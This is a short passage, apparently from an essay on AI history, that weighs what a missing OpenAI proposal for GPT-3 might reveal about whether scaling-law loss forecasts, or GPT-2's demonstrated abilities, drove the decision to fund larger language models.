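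The most useful missing document would be the proposal that OpenAI's leaders approved for GPT-3. If it included a loss forecast as justification for the budget, it would be the best evidence yet that predictability led labs to shift spending towards language models. If the justification was mainly what GPT-2 could do, the scaling laws may have influenced the model's size more than the decision to build it.
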